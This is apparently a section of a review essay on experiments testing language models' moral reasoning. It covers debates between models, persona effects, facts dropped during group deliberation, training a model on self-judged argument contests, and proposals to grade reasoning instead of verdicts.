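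By default, the models' main task was to find the correct verdict. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to focus on convincing their opponent, the models changed their minds less and agreed less often. Telling a debater to win thus makes the moral view they defend more likely to survive.

One result suggests that the models did more than copy verdicts. When two models moved from disagreement to agreement, the values they cited became 30–60% more similar, compared with 6–17% when they never agreed. The reasons they exchanged may have changed their verdicts, or the models may have adopted the reasons along with the verdict. All three models are now out of date, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that newer ones may behave differently.

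### Personas and points of view

An AI system's moral verdicts also depend on the persona it is given. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The personas judged relationship dilemmas, 131 in total, on which human raters were evenly split. They rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 (strongly the dilemma's author) to 5 (strongly the other party). Personas that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds.

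Ideology and personality had the largest effects on the ratings. Personas from the libertarian left blamed the author least, and those from the authoritarian right blamed the author most. In the debates, libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. Personas with open or agreeable personalities also reached agreement more often, though they were easier to persuade. A view may therefore survive debate because the personas who hold it are hard to persuade.

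None of the four models judged neutrally without a persona. Three tended to blame the author, and Qwen3 more often blamed the other party. Changing the point of view had a larger effect. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 when it judged as an outsider, 3.30 when it imagined being the author and 1.82 when it imagined being the author's opponent. When it took either side, it shifted blame towards the other person, although the facts of the case were the same.

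Liu and colleagues also measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to the rating it chose. Confidence rose during the debates whether or not the model changed its position. A model that ends a debate highly confident in its moral view might have been just as confident in the opposite view if the debate had gone differently, so its confidence is poor evidence that the view is correct.

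Reversing the speaking order in Liu and colleagues' debates did not significantly change how often the debaters agreed, which seems to conflict with Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' debaters each gave a rating before reading any other response. In the turn-taking discussions of Reddit posts, the second model gave its verdict after reading the first one's. If this explains the difference, asking every participant for an independent verdict at the start is an easy way to reduce conformity, and it also lets researchers see which participants changed their verdicts.

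### Facts that disappear during a discussion

A group can agree more while using less of what its members know. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) broke 710 disputed Reddit cases into short factual statements and identified the ones that could affect the verdict. It divided the statements among several copies of a model, gave the copies opposing initial views, and recorded which statements still appeared in their messages after each of three rounds.

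By the third round, groups of GPT-4.1 models in which every model heard all the others mentioned only about 47% of the important facts. When each model heard only some of the others, the figure was about 35%. Newer models did better, with about 77% for Gemini 3 and 78% for Qwen 3.5. The models' opinions converged over the same rounds.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because people in a discussion don't keep repeating a fact that everyone has accepted. But Wan and colleagues also report that losing facts harmed the models' moral judgments, and that the final verdicts stayed close to what the underlying model would have said anyway. In a discussion of fish farming, for example, a group might agree that welfare must be balanced against affordable food, and stop mentioning the evidence that injured fish behave more normally after painkillers. Their shared conclusion would then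 be less well informed than the positions they started from.

### Training a model to win arguments

The models in these experiments learned nothing from winning. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on its success in argument contests, hoping that if it argued better about moral questions, it would also judge them better.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large model found 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logical statements. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The check prevents a model from escaping the dilemma with an easy compromise, but it doesn't show which duty matters more.

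The model in training was a small version of Google's Gemma 4. For each dilemma, it wrote eight answers from an assigned ethical perspective, such as utilitarianism or Kant's philosophy. It then compared all 28 pairs of its own answers and chose the better argument in each. It judged every pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those that won.

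The model was a reasonably good judge of argument quality. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated. When it chose the same argument whichever came first, it agreed with the human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when the raters' preference was strong. However, it did not pick a consistent winner in about a third of the pairs.

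Training changed the model's style. Its answers contained fewer explanations with "because" and fewer concessions with "although", and many more statements about what someone "must" or "should" do. This happened under all five ethical perspectives, so the model had learned a way of speaking and not a moral theory. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested it on dilemmas, requests for advice and fables that it had not seen in training:

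| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model's verdicts were more stable and more direct, but there is no sign that they were better. It was about as likely as before to side with whichever party described the conflict, and slightly more likely to accept a questionable assumption in what the user said. For example, if a father asks how to stop his daughter making a fuss about eating meat, a model that accepts his framing will offer tactics without addressing whether her objection is sound. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching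 a verdict takes its premises from the question because they are easiest to find there. They have not tested this explanation.

The figures for framing call for caution because the models scored their own answers. A larger Gemma model found the problem in 54.3% of the original model's answers, compared with 5.2% under self-scoring. Both sets of scores rose after training, by 4.3 percentage points in the larger model's scoring, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either estimate of how common the problem is.

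The fables come closest of the experiment's questions to having known correct answers, since each has a single accepted moral. But identifying that moral is partly a test of reading comprehension. A model could identify the moral Aesop intended and still reject it, so the three-point drop is only weak evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse.

The verdicts were also easy to make more stable without training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues first showed the original model four carefully chosen examples, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with the storyteller much less often (26.8%). But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. It seems a model can become more stable without getting better at noticing what is wrong with a question. The trained model's stability also did not extend to judging human arguments. When it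 compared them, the order changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The study is a limited test of debate. It used one small model and trained each version only once, though two variations of the training produced the same general pattern. More importantly, the model had no opponent, although the judge considered whether its arguments dealt with foreseeable objections. An opponent might have attacked the user's framing, which the trained model had become worse at questioning. Whether the model would then have learned to question the framing depends on whether the judge rewarded the opponent for doing so.

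### Grading moral reasoning

Some philosophers think researchers should stop looking for correct verdicts and grade the reasoning instead. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often supplied by paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that combining their judgments can produce an inconsistent or unreasonable set of answers.

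They would rather ask of a model what we ask of each other in a society with many moral outlooks, which is to be reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent:

1. reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
2. can justify them with adequate reasons;
3. treats morally similar situations alike;
4. makes mistakes that are themselves reasonable.

Such an agent is predictable, and people who disagree with it can still cooperate with it. Researchers have begun to test some of this. Of the 69 papers, 28 measured consistency and 27 measured the quality of the reasoning, though often with simple checks or people's subjective ratings. None tested whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict. If a reason played no part in the verdict, refuting it in a debate gives the model no cause to change that verdict.

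These standards would catch much bad reasoning, but applying them still requires moral judgments. Someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, just as Rawls had to decide who counts as reasonable. The third standard is even harder to apply to factory farming, because Norcross and his critics disagree about whether Fred and the meat buyer are in morally similar situations. Norcross and Carl Cohen would probably both count as reasonable agents, so the standards would not settle their dispute.

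Snoswell and colleagues propose dividing moral reasoning into steps and comparing a model with human experts at each one. They also want to collect examples of good reasoning under several moral theories, train a model to recognise such reasoning, and use that model to train others. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' results suggest a risk in this plan. Their judge also recognised good arguments fairly well, but the model that learned from it became more decisive without judging any better. A confident tone might have less influence on a grader that checks each step, but researchers would have to test this.

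Another criticism from Snoswell and colleagues applies to every debate in this section. Nearly all tests of moral competence give the model a short description of morally relevant facts that somebody has already picked out. They say this does 99% of the work for the model. A person visiting a fish farm has to notice for themselves that the tanks are crowded or that many of the fish are injured.

An opponent could help moral reasoning by bringing out relevant facts, and researchers could measure that help without knowing the correct verdict. They could give two debaters the full records of a fish farm and see whether the second finds relevant facts that the first left out. Norcross and Cohen might well agree that an injury rate is relevant even if they disagree about what follows from it, and a judge could check the rate in the records.
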